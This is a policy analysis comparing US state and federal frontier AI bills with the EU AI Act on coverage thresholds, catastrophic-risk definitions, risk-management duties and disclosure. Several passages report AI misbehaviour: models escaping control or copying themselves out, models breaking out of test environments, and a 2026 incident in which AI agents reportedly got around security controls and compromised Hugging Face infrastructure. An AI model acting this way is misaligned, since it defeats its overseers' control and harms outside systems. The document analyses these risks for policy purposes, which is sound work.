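The main argument for a high threshold is that it protects startups. An early version of SB 53 determined coverage by compute alone. In July 2025 a committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid burdening smaller startups, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). The state chamber of commerce and a group of technology trade associations still opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it further. By September lawmakers had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and removed models below the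 compute threshold from the bill, changes the Assembly describes as responses to the opposition.

This fivefold increase in about two months came from a negotiation over who should bear the costs and had little to do with new evidence about danger. The bill passed. There is still a reasonable argument for the increase, since the companies furthest ahead will usually encounter a new danger first and can best afford to measure it. But the argument weakens over time, because a capability that only the leaders have this year may be within reach of a much smaller company next year.

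Critics of compute thresholds emphasise that the price of compute falls over time. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If the hourly price halves, the same run costs about $70 million. A law with only a compute threshold will cover more companies as prices fall, whether or not their models have become more dangerous. A law that also sets a $100 million threshold for training costs, as SB 1047 did, would cover this model at the first price but not at the second, even though the model is the same.

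Better methods let developers get the same capability from fewer operations, which causes the reverse problem. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with a reported cost of about $6 million. R1 was built on a model with 37 billion parameters active on each token, which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The approximation puts that training at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, below both the US threshold and the EU's 10^25.

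Distillation makes the problem worse. Suppose the developer of the model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations uses that model's answers to train a small model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, or 1.5% of the original's total, yet the small model may be able to do much of what the original can. New York's $5 million test for distilled models addressed this case. CSIS thinks the release of R1 prompted the test, and suggests that legislators removed it because naming one technique would not catch small, powerful models made in other ways.

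Many models now reason at length before answering, and they often do better when given more time. None of the thresholds in these texts include this computation, because it happens after training. A customer with a large computing budget could get better results from a model than its developer did in testing, without any change in the training compute figure.

Compute is still a useful threshold because a company can estimate it before training starts, whereas a threshold based on dangerous capabilities would require the tests that the law is supposed to trigger. Compute works well enough as a first filter if someone can add the models it misses. The EU can do this through its power of designation, but a developer below the threshold then cannot be certain that it will stay outside the heavier duties. Without such a power, a US regulator that found a dangerous model just below 10^26 operations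 would have to wait for new legislation.

### Should the law regulate the company instead?

Some scholars would regulate companies rather than individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach, which they call "entity-based regulation", in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Such a law would apply to companies that pass a threshold, such as a level of annual spending on AI research, and would cover how they manage risk across all their work. A company could not escape a duty by making a model smaller, and the regulator would not need a new threshold whenever training methods changed.

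US texts already base duties partly on the developer. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements tiered by "the size of a frontier AI developer". But the requirements apply only to companies that train a frontier model, and the framework each company writes has to cover only its frontier models. The framework would not have to cover the small distilled model above, even if the largest developer in the country had made it.

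The main objection to deciding coverage by company rather than by model is that a small company can also produce a dangerous model, which a company test would miss, as a revenue test does now. A company test could also cover too much, because a large company may spend a billion dollars on AI for sorting parcels or recommending films. A workable compromise would keep a compute threshold for entry but extend the largest developers' duties to any of their models that shows a dangerous capability. This would cover dangerous distilled models that fall below the compute threshold, but only at the largest developers.

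### Derivatives and open-weight models

Most companies that build on a frontier model fine-tune an existing one instead of training their own. Suppose a law firm downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. The firm's version took more than 10^26 operations in total, so on a broad reading of the counting rule the firm has trained a frontier model. That reading is hard to reconcile with the July bill, which defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. The law firm itself used one ten-thousandth of that quantity. Still, it would be better for the bill to specify whose operations count than to leave the question to a court.

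SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned model only if the additional training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For a model with 500 billion parameters, that much compute means at least 10 trillion tokens of further training, far more than an ordinary business would use. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Both rules exempt ordinary fine-tuners, but they also exempt anyone who uses little compute to remove a model's safeguards.

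The FRONTIER Act does not exempt developers that publish their models' weights. The bill defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, which describes an open release. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had sold access to a model for a year and then decided to publish its weights would have to issue a new transparency report. That is sensible, because releasing the weights lets outsiders strip out protections that the developer had controlled. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not models that pose systemic risk, its term for the most capable ones.

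It is harder to decide who should be responsible for an open model after its release, because the original developer no longer controls it and anyone who fine-tunes it will usually be too small to have any duties. The US texts address this mainly by requiring the developer to assess the model before release. Because so much depends on that one assessment, it should test what the model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards.

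### Foreign developers, affiliates and deployers

A frontier developer can be based outside the United States. The July bill applies to any entity operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", and its revenue test is not limited to US sales. New York covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such limit, and Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply to companies outside California. The EU's duties apply to models placed on the European market, wherever the developer is based.

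A US law is harder to enforce against some foreign developers than others. A Chinese company with American customers and offices would risk losing them if it ignored the law. One that only posts its model weights online may have no assets a US court could seize, and people can keep using copies they have already downloaded. American developers can fairly complain that the law is harder for them to ignore than for such a competitor. But exempting foreign companies would increase this disparity and give developers a reason to move abroad.

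Affiliate rules stop a rich parent company from avoiding coverage by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with little revenue. If the parent earns $40 billion and the subsidiary $20 million, both California and New York add the two together. The July bill has a similar rule, but it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or that another controls, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its AI subsidiary directly. The sponsors surely did not intend this, and adding "directly or" before the phrase would fix it. The bill also does not define control, so it is unclear whether an investor with a large minority stake would count as an affiliate.

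Companies that only use AI mostly fall outside these laws. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reported that the federal draft in June left most deployers outside its direct scope, and the July bill puts its duties on companies that train models. A bank that uses a frontier model to answer customers has no duties under that bill. Neither does a company that connects someone else's model to powerful tools, or gives it much more time to reason, and so makes it more capable than when its developer tested it. Drafters have good reason to exempt the bank, but the second company has added risk that only the original developer has to assess.

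New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, along with Empire AI, a state research consortium, while SB 53 has no such exemption. Few universities could afford a training run of 10^26 operations today, so the difference will matter only if costs keep falling.

### Who may move the line?

In California, only the legislature can change the thresholds. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, which could widen or narrow coverage. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power in the negotiations that also raised the revenue threshold.

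The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary of commerce for AI security, a new post, raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The under secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. The June draft provided only for annual recommendations from the director of CAISI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

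The one-way rule assures companies below the threshold that an official cannot extend the law to them, and it prevents the law from spreading to ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. But it conflicts with the bill's requirement that the under secretary set each threshold where it will cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances make smaller models more capable, which is often a reason to lower the threshold. An official who concluded that 3 × 10^25 operations were now enough to build a dangerous model could publish that finding but could not lower the threshold to that level.

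In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold as technology changes, and a provider above it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. Congress could keep more control while still allowing the threshold to fall, for example by letting the under secretary propose a lower one that would take effect unless Congress passed a law to stop it. It could also keep the general threshold and allow individual models to be designated, with published reasons and a right of appeal. Designation would burden startups less than a lower threshold, because covering one dangerous small model would not bring every developer of a similarly sized model under the law.

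## Which harms should the duties address?

A large developer's safety framework must address catastrophic risk, so the definition of that term largely determines what the company must plan for. Most US texts now follow California's wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces that wording in full. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat it almost word for word, while the FRONTIER Act changes a few important phrases.

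The core definition is the same in all these texts. The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model could contribute in three ways: by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or by escaping control. In SB 53, the weapons are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN).

A risk must both meet the size test and involve one of these routes. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the size test and the routes side by side, so readers could think any one of them is enough.

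### The definition, element by element

"Foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody could reasonably have expected, and "material" excludes trivial ones. None of the texts sets a probability threshold. Suppose a developer estimates that its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, but the company's lawyers could still argue that the attack is too unlikely for the risk to be material. New York's original bill set a stricter test, requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A 5% chance of a mass-casualty attack would probably fail that test, though most people would call it material.

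A harm counts only if the model contributes materially to it, though the model need not be the main cause. Correcting the spelling in an attacker's plan, for example, is not a material contribution. The texts also exclude information already public in substantially similar form, unless the other source is a foundation model. Without that exception, a developer could excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives a similar one.

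The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, partly undoes this protection, probably by accident. California's weapons provision covers "expert-level assistance", whereas the Act covers "assistance that is not publicly available". Once one company releases a model that gives such help to anyone, the Act, read literally, no longer covers the same help from other models, because that help is already publicly available.

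The size test leaves out a lot of economic harm. Only property damage or loss counts toward the $1 billion, so wages lost during a shutdown probably do not. The FRONTIER Act and New York's law also exclude falls in share value. If an attack costs a company $200 million in repairs and takes $5 billion off its market value, only the $200 million counts.

The thresholds are political choices, and they have changed. SB 1047 would have counted damage of $500 million, and CSIS found that the casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50 in the final text of SB 53. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a California bill, AB 1, that would lower the casualty threshold to a single death or serious injury, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). This threshold matters less for weapons than for the other routes, because a developer can test whether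 its model helps someone make a nerve agent, but the number of victims depends on how the attacker uses the agent.

The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up over many separate events, however large the total. None of the texts defines an incident, so people could dispute whether many small harms caused by one system count as one.

The three routes exclude most of the remaining harms. In the state laws, the weapons route does not cover cyber weapons, and the cyberattack route applies only when nobody is meaningfully supervising the model, so neither covers a criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid. The FRONTIER Act closes this gap by adding cyber weapons to the weapons route, though it does not define them. The cyberattack route also covers murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by deception, but not arson, so it would not cover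 a model that burned down an empty warehouse. A model that does exactly what its developer designed it to do has not evaded control, even if the design is harmful. The texts also exclude lawful federal government activity, which would include lawful military operations.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the European market. That impact can come from the number of people the models reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, and it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

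The Code of Practice makes this broad definition more manageable by requiring companies that sign its safety chapter to always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups, or of people who make important decisions. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over what they find.

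Suppose thousands of employers use one model to rank job applicants, and it consistently marks down people from one ethnic group. This discrimination would fall outside the US definition because it causes no deaths or property damage. In the EU, the developer would have to consider whether it was a systemic risk to fundamental rights.

The EU's list of serious incidents, which CSIS compares with the US size thresholds, determines only what a company must report after an incident, so it is a poor guide to which risks the company must plan for.

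### Four test cases

The US definition covers risks as well as disasters that have already happened. An event too small to meet the size test can still reveal a capability that the developer's framework must address. The table shows risks and past events separately for SB 53 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which give the same results in these cases.

| Case | US texts: is the event itself a catastrophe? | US texts: must the framework address the risk? | EU: is it a systemic risk? |
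|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack stops hospitals, $300 million in damage | Only if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury | Yes, if a larger attack is foreseeable | Yes |
| Thousands of small frauds | Only if they form a single incident | Only if they could form a single incident | Possibly |
| Chatbot encourages self-harm in many users | No | No | Possibly |
| Model copies itself out and does no further harm | No | Yes | Yes |

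Suppose a model acting on its own shuts down the computers of forty hospitals for a week. The damage is less than a third of the $1 billion threshold, so whether the attack qualifies depends on how many patients die or suffer serious injury because doctors cannot treat them. But a developer that knows its model can do this can foresee an attack on four hundred hospitals, so its framework would have to address the capability even if the first attack injured nobody. The EU's Code covers the risk as a cyberattack whether or not a person directs it. The only other measure that could cover an attack directed by a person is the FRONTIER Act, through its cyber weapons clause.

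For the frauds, suppose AI agents cheat 200,000 people out of $6,000 each, a total of $1.2 billion. That total passes the size test, and theft by deception is a listed crime. If one coordinated group of agents ran the whole campaign unsupervised, a regulator could argue that it was a single incident. If thousands of people each used the model for their own frauds, neither US text would cover them, because the incidents would be separate and people would be supervising the model. The EU definition could cover either version as harm to society at scale, but fraud is not one of the Code's four compulsory risks.

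The clearest gap in the US texts is their failure to cover a chatbot that encourages suicide. If 80 people died by suicide over a year after the same chatbot encouraged them, there would be more than 50 deaths, but in separate incidents. None of the routes would fit either, because the chatbot did not help with a weapon or evade anyone's control, and a prosecutor would struggle to call its conduct murder or assault. Lowering the threshold to one death, as AB 1 would, removes the single-incident problem, but the law still would not cover the chatbot unless legislators also added a route for it. A European developer would have to consider the chatbot as a possible risk to public health.

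A model can escape its developer's control without hurting anyone. Under both US texts, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer must still plan for this risk, since the model could go on to cause a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would also require the developer to report an escape that injures nobody, which SB 53 generally does not. The EU's Code covers such an escape as loss of control.

An event in 2026 combined features of the first and last cases. In Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a lawyer described hundreds of AI agents coordinating, getting around security controls and compromising outside infrastructure. The agents were OpenAI's, and the target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' conduct fits the cyberattack and control routes, but the reported harm was far below the size test. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear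 whether California law required anyone to report the attack.

### The case for a narrow list

Industry and some safety groups want the duties to cover only a few extreme risks. A regulator with a small staff can check a handful of tests for dangerous capabilities more easily than it can judge a model's effect on society. A company can also prepare for a specific list of risks, and a court can tell whether it did. Extreme harms are also harder to remedy, since a court can order compensation for a victim of fraud but no payment could make up for an engineered pandemic.

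Reported incidents have weakened critics' earlier objection that such dangers were speculative. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites several apparent attempts by individuals to create bioweapons with AI products.

The claim that a narrow list is easy to measure is only partly true. Khan agrees that fewer categories are easier to administer, but nobody can yet measure two of the four in OpenAI's blueprint, loss of control and AI's ability to improve itself. Khan also considers the narrow scope convenient for developers, who would avoid the continuing costs of complying with rules on everyday harms.

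A narrow list also loses much of its advantage if the law does not define its main term. OpenAI's blueprint relies on "severe risk" for its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability, but Khan notes that it never defines the phrase. It lists subjects such as cyberattacks and CBRN weapons without saying how much harm counts as severe. Suppose an employee finds that a model can help someone disable a town's water supply for a day. The company could decide that this was not severe and skip further tests, and the employee would not know whether the law protected a report to the government. SB 53's definition has gaps, but the company and the employee could at least cite it to support their positions.

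### The case for including present harms

Civil rights, consumer and child-safety groups object that a narrow list leaves out harms people suffer now, such as fraud, discrimination, loss of privacy and chatbots that harm children. These harms are no less serious for happening one at a time. Eighty deaths in separate homes are a greater loss than 51 in one explosion, yet only the explosion could meet the US size test. Developers also know the most about how their models behave, whether the danger is a pathogen or a conversation with a teenager.

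Safety groups and other campaigners are not as neatly divided as this suggests. The Secure AI Project, a safety group, supports AB 1. Andrew Doris, a policy director there, said that SB 53 may have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe". A lower threshold would extend the law to smaller disasters, but it would do little for people harmed in ways the law does not list.

Supporters of the narrow list reply that other laws already deal with present harms. Fraud is a crime whether or not it involves AI, and employment law forbids discrimination by software as well as by managers. California has separate laws on chatbots and deepfake pornography. Congress could work on present harms and catastrophic risks in parallel. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two proposals that Democrats released on the same day: a House draft that would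 make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and a Senate framework for catastrophic risks.

This reply works only if the other laws remain in force. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the June draft of the Great American AI Act "trades away existing and future child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws". The Washington Examiner read the draft more narrowly, reporting that it would override a California law on disclosing training data but not the chatbot and deepfake laws. Haworth's warning is more convincing for future laws. A state law requiring developers to train models not to encourage self-harm would regulate how companies build models, which the draft would bar states from doing for three years.

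Adding more harms to a federal law could weaken existing protections against them. OpenAI's blueprint would displace state laws that address "the same frontier safety risks", a phrase that Khan thinks will lead to years of litigation unless Congress defines it precisely. Under a clause like that, putting child safety on the federal list could displace the state laws that now protect children. New York's RAISE Act is a better model because its duties add to those in other laws and do not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. With a similar clause, Congress could keep the federal list short without removing existing protections against other harms.

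## What should a legal duty to manage risk require?

A duty to manage risk determines what a developer's plan must contain and, in the stricter bills, how well the plan must work. The steps in such a plan come from older industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows international standards in dividing the work into five stages: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, judging whether they are acceptable, and reducing them. Under those standards, an organisation decides during planning how much risk it will accept. It matters that this decision comes before the test results, because a company that has already set a launch date has a reason to find its results acceptable.

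### One risk, from threat to decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model it is finishing could help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff first describe who might try, what they would try to make, and where they would fail without help. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the three most common threats in the twelve company frameworks compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023.

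The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must add protection. In December 2025, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use such a weapon. OpenAI's was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind also compared its models with a world without generative AI. The baseline matters a lot because a developer that compared its model with rivals' current chatbots might find that it gave almost no extra help, even if all the models were dangerous.

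Testing usually starts with written questions, because they take few resources. A better test is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools. Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included such trials with novices. These trials need many people. Suppose 20% of novices can complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure without the model, and 35% can with it. The developer needs about 135 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 in each, it would miss the difference about four times in five. Testers also have to draw out everything the model can do, for example by removing its refusals and giving it tools. METR found commitments of this kind in seven of the twelve frameworks.

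If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers, and protecting its weights from theft. Testers then attack these safeguards. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than about 0.3% of the time. A million such attempts could still succeed up to about 3,000 times, and real attackers may use methods the testers never tried.

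The developer next estimates the remaining risk. Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to use the model for an attack, three get past the safeguards, and the model's help raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The added probability of a successful attack is 3 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 0.0027 a year, or about 1 in 370. If a successful attack would kill a million people, the model adds an expected 2,700 deaths a year. The developer has almost no data for any of these inputs.

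Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, restrict it, keep it for internal use or hold it back. Nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. The developer has to repeat the cycle when the model changes, since a new tool or more training can mean that old test results are no longer valid.

### Follow your own plan

SB 53 requires less than the other measures here. A large developer must publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" a list of subjects, including thresholds, and must follow it. A court could penalise a company for leaving out a subject or breaking a commitment, but not for choosing a threshold that no model is likely to reach.

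Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as favoring transparency over control or restrictions on capability, in the belief that disclosure will produce the information later policy needs. That is a reasonable first step when nobody agrees on the right threshold, because lawmakers can compare the companies' answers. But it works only if the answers are precise enough to compare, and a phrase like "significantly help" is not very precise.

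The EU Code of Practice is somewhat stricter on this point. Signatories choose their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and at least one must be above the level the model has reached.

### Meet minimum contents set by rule

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the under secretary of commerce for AI security would write minimum requirements for frameworks after public comment and review them every year. A regulator could act against a company whose framework fell short of those requirements, even if the company followed it perfectly. The rules might require every developer to set a threshold for how much help a model gives novices, or to run an uplift trial before release.

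It is less clear whether the rules could set how safe a model must be. The bill authorises minimum requirements for frameworks, and a developer could argue that this covers only which topics a framework must address. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan calls the rulemaking authority "narrow", which would help that argument. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so Congress should state in the bill whether the rules can set safety levels.

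The bill from the U.S. House of Representatives also has a gap in its list of what a framework must cover. The list includes setting thresholds, assessing models against them and reviewing "such mitigation", but no item requires the developer to explain how it applies safeguards. The bill's definition of a framework does mention mitigating risk, and the under secretary could probably fill the gap by rule, but adding the missing item to the list would be simpler.

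### Exercise a duty of care

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions, even if it never promised them and no regulator listed them. According to Stan, a draft from Senate negotiators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators had not published any text by mid-September.

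American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A party is careless if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a filter costing $100 million a year would cut the number of people who get past the developer's safeguards from three to one. Expected deaths would fall from 2,700 to 900, so the filter would cost about $56,000 per death avoided. A developer that knew this and left the filter out would find it very hard to defend itself.

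A duty of care is attractive mainly because the precautions it requires change with the technology. A company also cannot escape liability just by showing that its rivals are equally careless, because courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. But a developer may learn what the law required only when a court rules, which would be too late after a pandemic. The words "with the goal of" could also weaken the duty if courts read them as a test of the company's intentions, because a developer that sincerely aimed to prevent disaster could then meet the duty even if it did a poor job.

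### Meet standards set by government

The SAFE AI Act's government standards would let a regulator hold a developer accountable for results, even if its framework looked good. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs presents the bill as a response to companies that "write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments. Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, emphasises that developers would get clear rules.

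Such standards could take the form of hazard levels. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal, would give federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to define levels of danger and the safeguards for each. It models these levels on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. The comparison is helpful but limited, because a laboratory normally knows which pathogens it holds, whereas an AI developer has to discover what its model can do, and those capabilities may change when a customer connects the model to new software.

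The same failure leads to different results under the four legal forms. The entries for the Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act are less certain because the results would depend on final wording or on standards that do not exist yet.

| Developer's failure | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July version | Senate duty of care | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a threshold too high for any model to reach | No breach | Breach if the rules set a minimum level | Probably a breach | Breach if the standards set the threshold |
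| Skips a test promised in its framework | Breach | Breach | Breach if skipping it was unreasonable | Breach if the standards require the test |
| Leaves out a cheap, effective safeguard it never promised | No breach | Breach if the rules require the safeguard | Breach | Breach if the standards require the safeguard |
| Takes every known precaution, but the model still helps an attacker | No breach | Probably no breach of the framework duty | Probably no breach | Breach if the standards set a result the model fails to meet |

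### Limit how fast capabilities grow

The argument for the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth is that every other step takes time. If a careful uplift trial takes three months and the developer replaces its model every six weeks, the results will always describe an obsolete model. Like a halt, a limit would postpone benefits and could help foreign rivals, though these objections are weaker against a limit.

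To limit capability growth, a regulator must measure capability. If it used test scores, a developer could delay its last round of training until after the official test. If it used a single average score, a model might stay within the limit while improving very quickly at biology.

California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in early December, would place two limits on the largest AI developers from April 2027, neither of which depends on measuring capability. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that these developers could use only a set percentage of their computing power for frontier research and development. They would also have to wait a set period after a model's weights last changed before using it to automate that research, though they could still test it and sell access to it. The bill would apply to developers that spend more than $1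 billion a year on such research and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues hope the bill will slow AI development, and they advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project.

Inspectors can check computing records more easily than they can judge intelligence, but a percentage cap allows more research computing as a company grows. With a cap of 50%, a developer with a million chips could use 500,000 for research, and after doubling its stock it could use a million. The waiting period, which resembles the 60 to 90 days Amodei has suggested, does not have this weakness. It would give testers a fixed amount of time with each model before that model helped build the next.

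### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

A law that requires models to be safe needs a test for how much risk is acceptable. The July FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the developer expects benefits of $50 billion a year, and each life is valued at $13 million, close to the figure US agencies use when they assess safety rules. If attackers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success with the model's help, the 2,700 expected deaths count as about $35 billion, and the model passes. The model would fail if the chance were 1 in 500, because the 5,700 expected deaths would count as about $74 billion, but no ethical experiment could tell which of the two probabilities is right.

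Under the bill, an IVO would do the weighing for the largest developers, using methods that it had proposed in its licence application and the under secretary had approved. The developer would presumably supply much of the evidence, including its forecast of the benefits, which it has an incentive to overstate. The bill sets no value for a life and no period over which to count benefits. An IVO has a reason to be cautious, because it can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to fail the test. It would keep its licence if it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

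The test's comparison of totals is a more serious flaw than the missing numbers. In the example, the model passes with $50 billion of benefits against $35 billion of risk, so the developer could leave out the $100 million filter that would prevent 1,800 expected deaths. A duty of care would require the filter. Comparing totals also lets a more profitable model be more dangerous. The bill also does not specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those beyond what existing models provide. If a safer rival can do nearly the same work, the extra benefit might be only $2 billion, and the model would fail.

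Supporters of the test can fairly answer that no useful technology is free of risk. A rule that ignored benefits might block a model that prevents more deaths than it causes. But other safety rules often set a limit on harm before anyone counts the benefits. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish general business standards, which treat risk as including opportunities, from safety standards, which define it by the probability and severity of harm to people, and they give priority to the latter for frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act's test is closer to the business approach. Congress could improve it by setting a maximum probability of catastrophe and requiring every reasonable safeguard even when the risk is below that limit, though someone would still have to estimate the probability.

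### What nobody can measure yet

That estimate is the weakest part of the cycle. Ziosi and colleagues find little stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier risks, because the technology changes fast. Most existing AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and assume a system with a defined use, such as reading X-rays. A frontier model has no such defined use, and what it can do depends on the user's instructions, the tools attached to it and the products that other companies build around it. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

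This is why Khan, in the review for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), calls OpenAI's blueprint "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". A law requiring an audit next year would not ensure that the missing test methods are developed by then.

Lawmakers can impose some duties before the science is settled. Ziosi and colleagues sort open problems into those where scientists lack consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it well. They do not propose solutions, but the distinction is useful for drafting a law. Congress can already require companies to list foreseeable misuses, which needs no new science. It can also require them to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, as other industries do. For the probability of a catastrophe, a law can reasonably require companies to publish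 an estimate with its assumptions and range of uncertainty, but a precise limit would be mostly guesswork.

### Who should write the standard?

Companies want flexible standards based on industry practice because the science is changing quickly. A test that separated safe models from dangerous ones two years ago may be useless once every model passes it or every model fails. The companies also disagree about how exact a threshold should be. According to METR, Microsoft preferred descriptions in words because assessment methods were still new, while xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, relied heavily on benchmark scores. A regulator that chose one of these approaches in 2025 might have chosen the wrong one.

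In the September letter that ARI published, the civil society coalition replies that companies must not write their own rules and that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. The coalition also complains that the public cannot tell whether companies follow best practices or even their own commitments. Publishing a threshold lets outsiders see that it is weak but doesn't give anyone the power to change it.

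Each side is right about a different part of the standard. Developers know more than officials about how to test a model, and their methods will keep changing. But they have no special authority to decide how many expected deaths the public should accept in return for a better model. That is not a technical question, and developers stand to earn more if the accepted number is higher.

Regulators could take a middle course by setting the required level of safety and approving industry's methods for showing it. In August, ARI (2026) proposed holding each developer's published framework to minimum federal standards. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who will chair the House Democratic Caucus from January, also wants Congress to set broad standards and leave the details to agencies, according to *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026). A few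 safeguards can go in the statute itself because they will make sense whatever the next generation of models looks like. One is the requirement that developers be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, which is part of a bill described in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

Aviation offers a precedent: since 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration has set broad safety requirements for small aeroplanes and accepted technical standards from industry committees as a way to meet them. Similarly, an AI regulator might require developers to show that a model gives novices no significant help with a biological weapon, and approve a particular uplift trial as proof. A developer with a better test could ask the regulator to approve that instead. Without enough expert staff to reject bad tests, the regulator would end up approving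 whatever tests developers submitted.

It would also have to work quickly. Lieu's model is HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law, which left much of the detail to the health department. Most health providers did not have to comply with its main privacy rule until 2003. An AI law could avoid a similar gap by including temporary minimum standards that apply until the agency replaces them.

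## What must be disclosed, to whom, and what may be withheld?

Outsiders can hold a company to a safety standard only if they see some evidence, whether the company or the government wrote the standard. Frontier AI laws divide that evidence among four audiences. The public gets the safety framework and a report on each new model. The regulator also gets confidential filings about models in internal use. Where a law requires auditors, they see the original records. Customers who build products on a model mostly get what the public gets.

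### Who receives what, and when

In California and New York, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Without this rule, a company could quietly delete a commitment it was about to break. The rule still lets a company make the change before explaining it.

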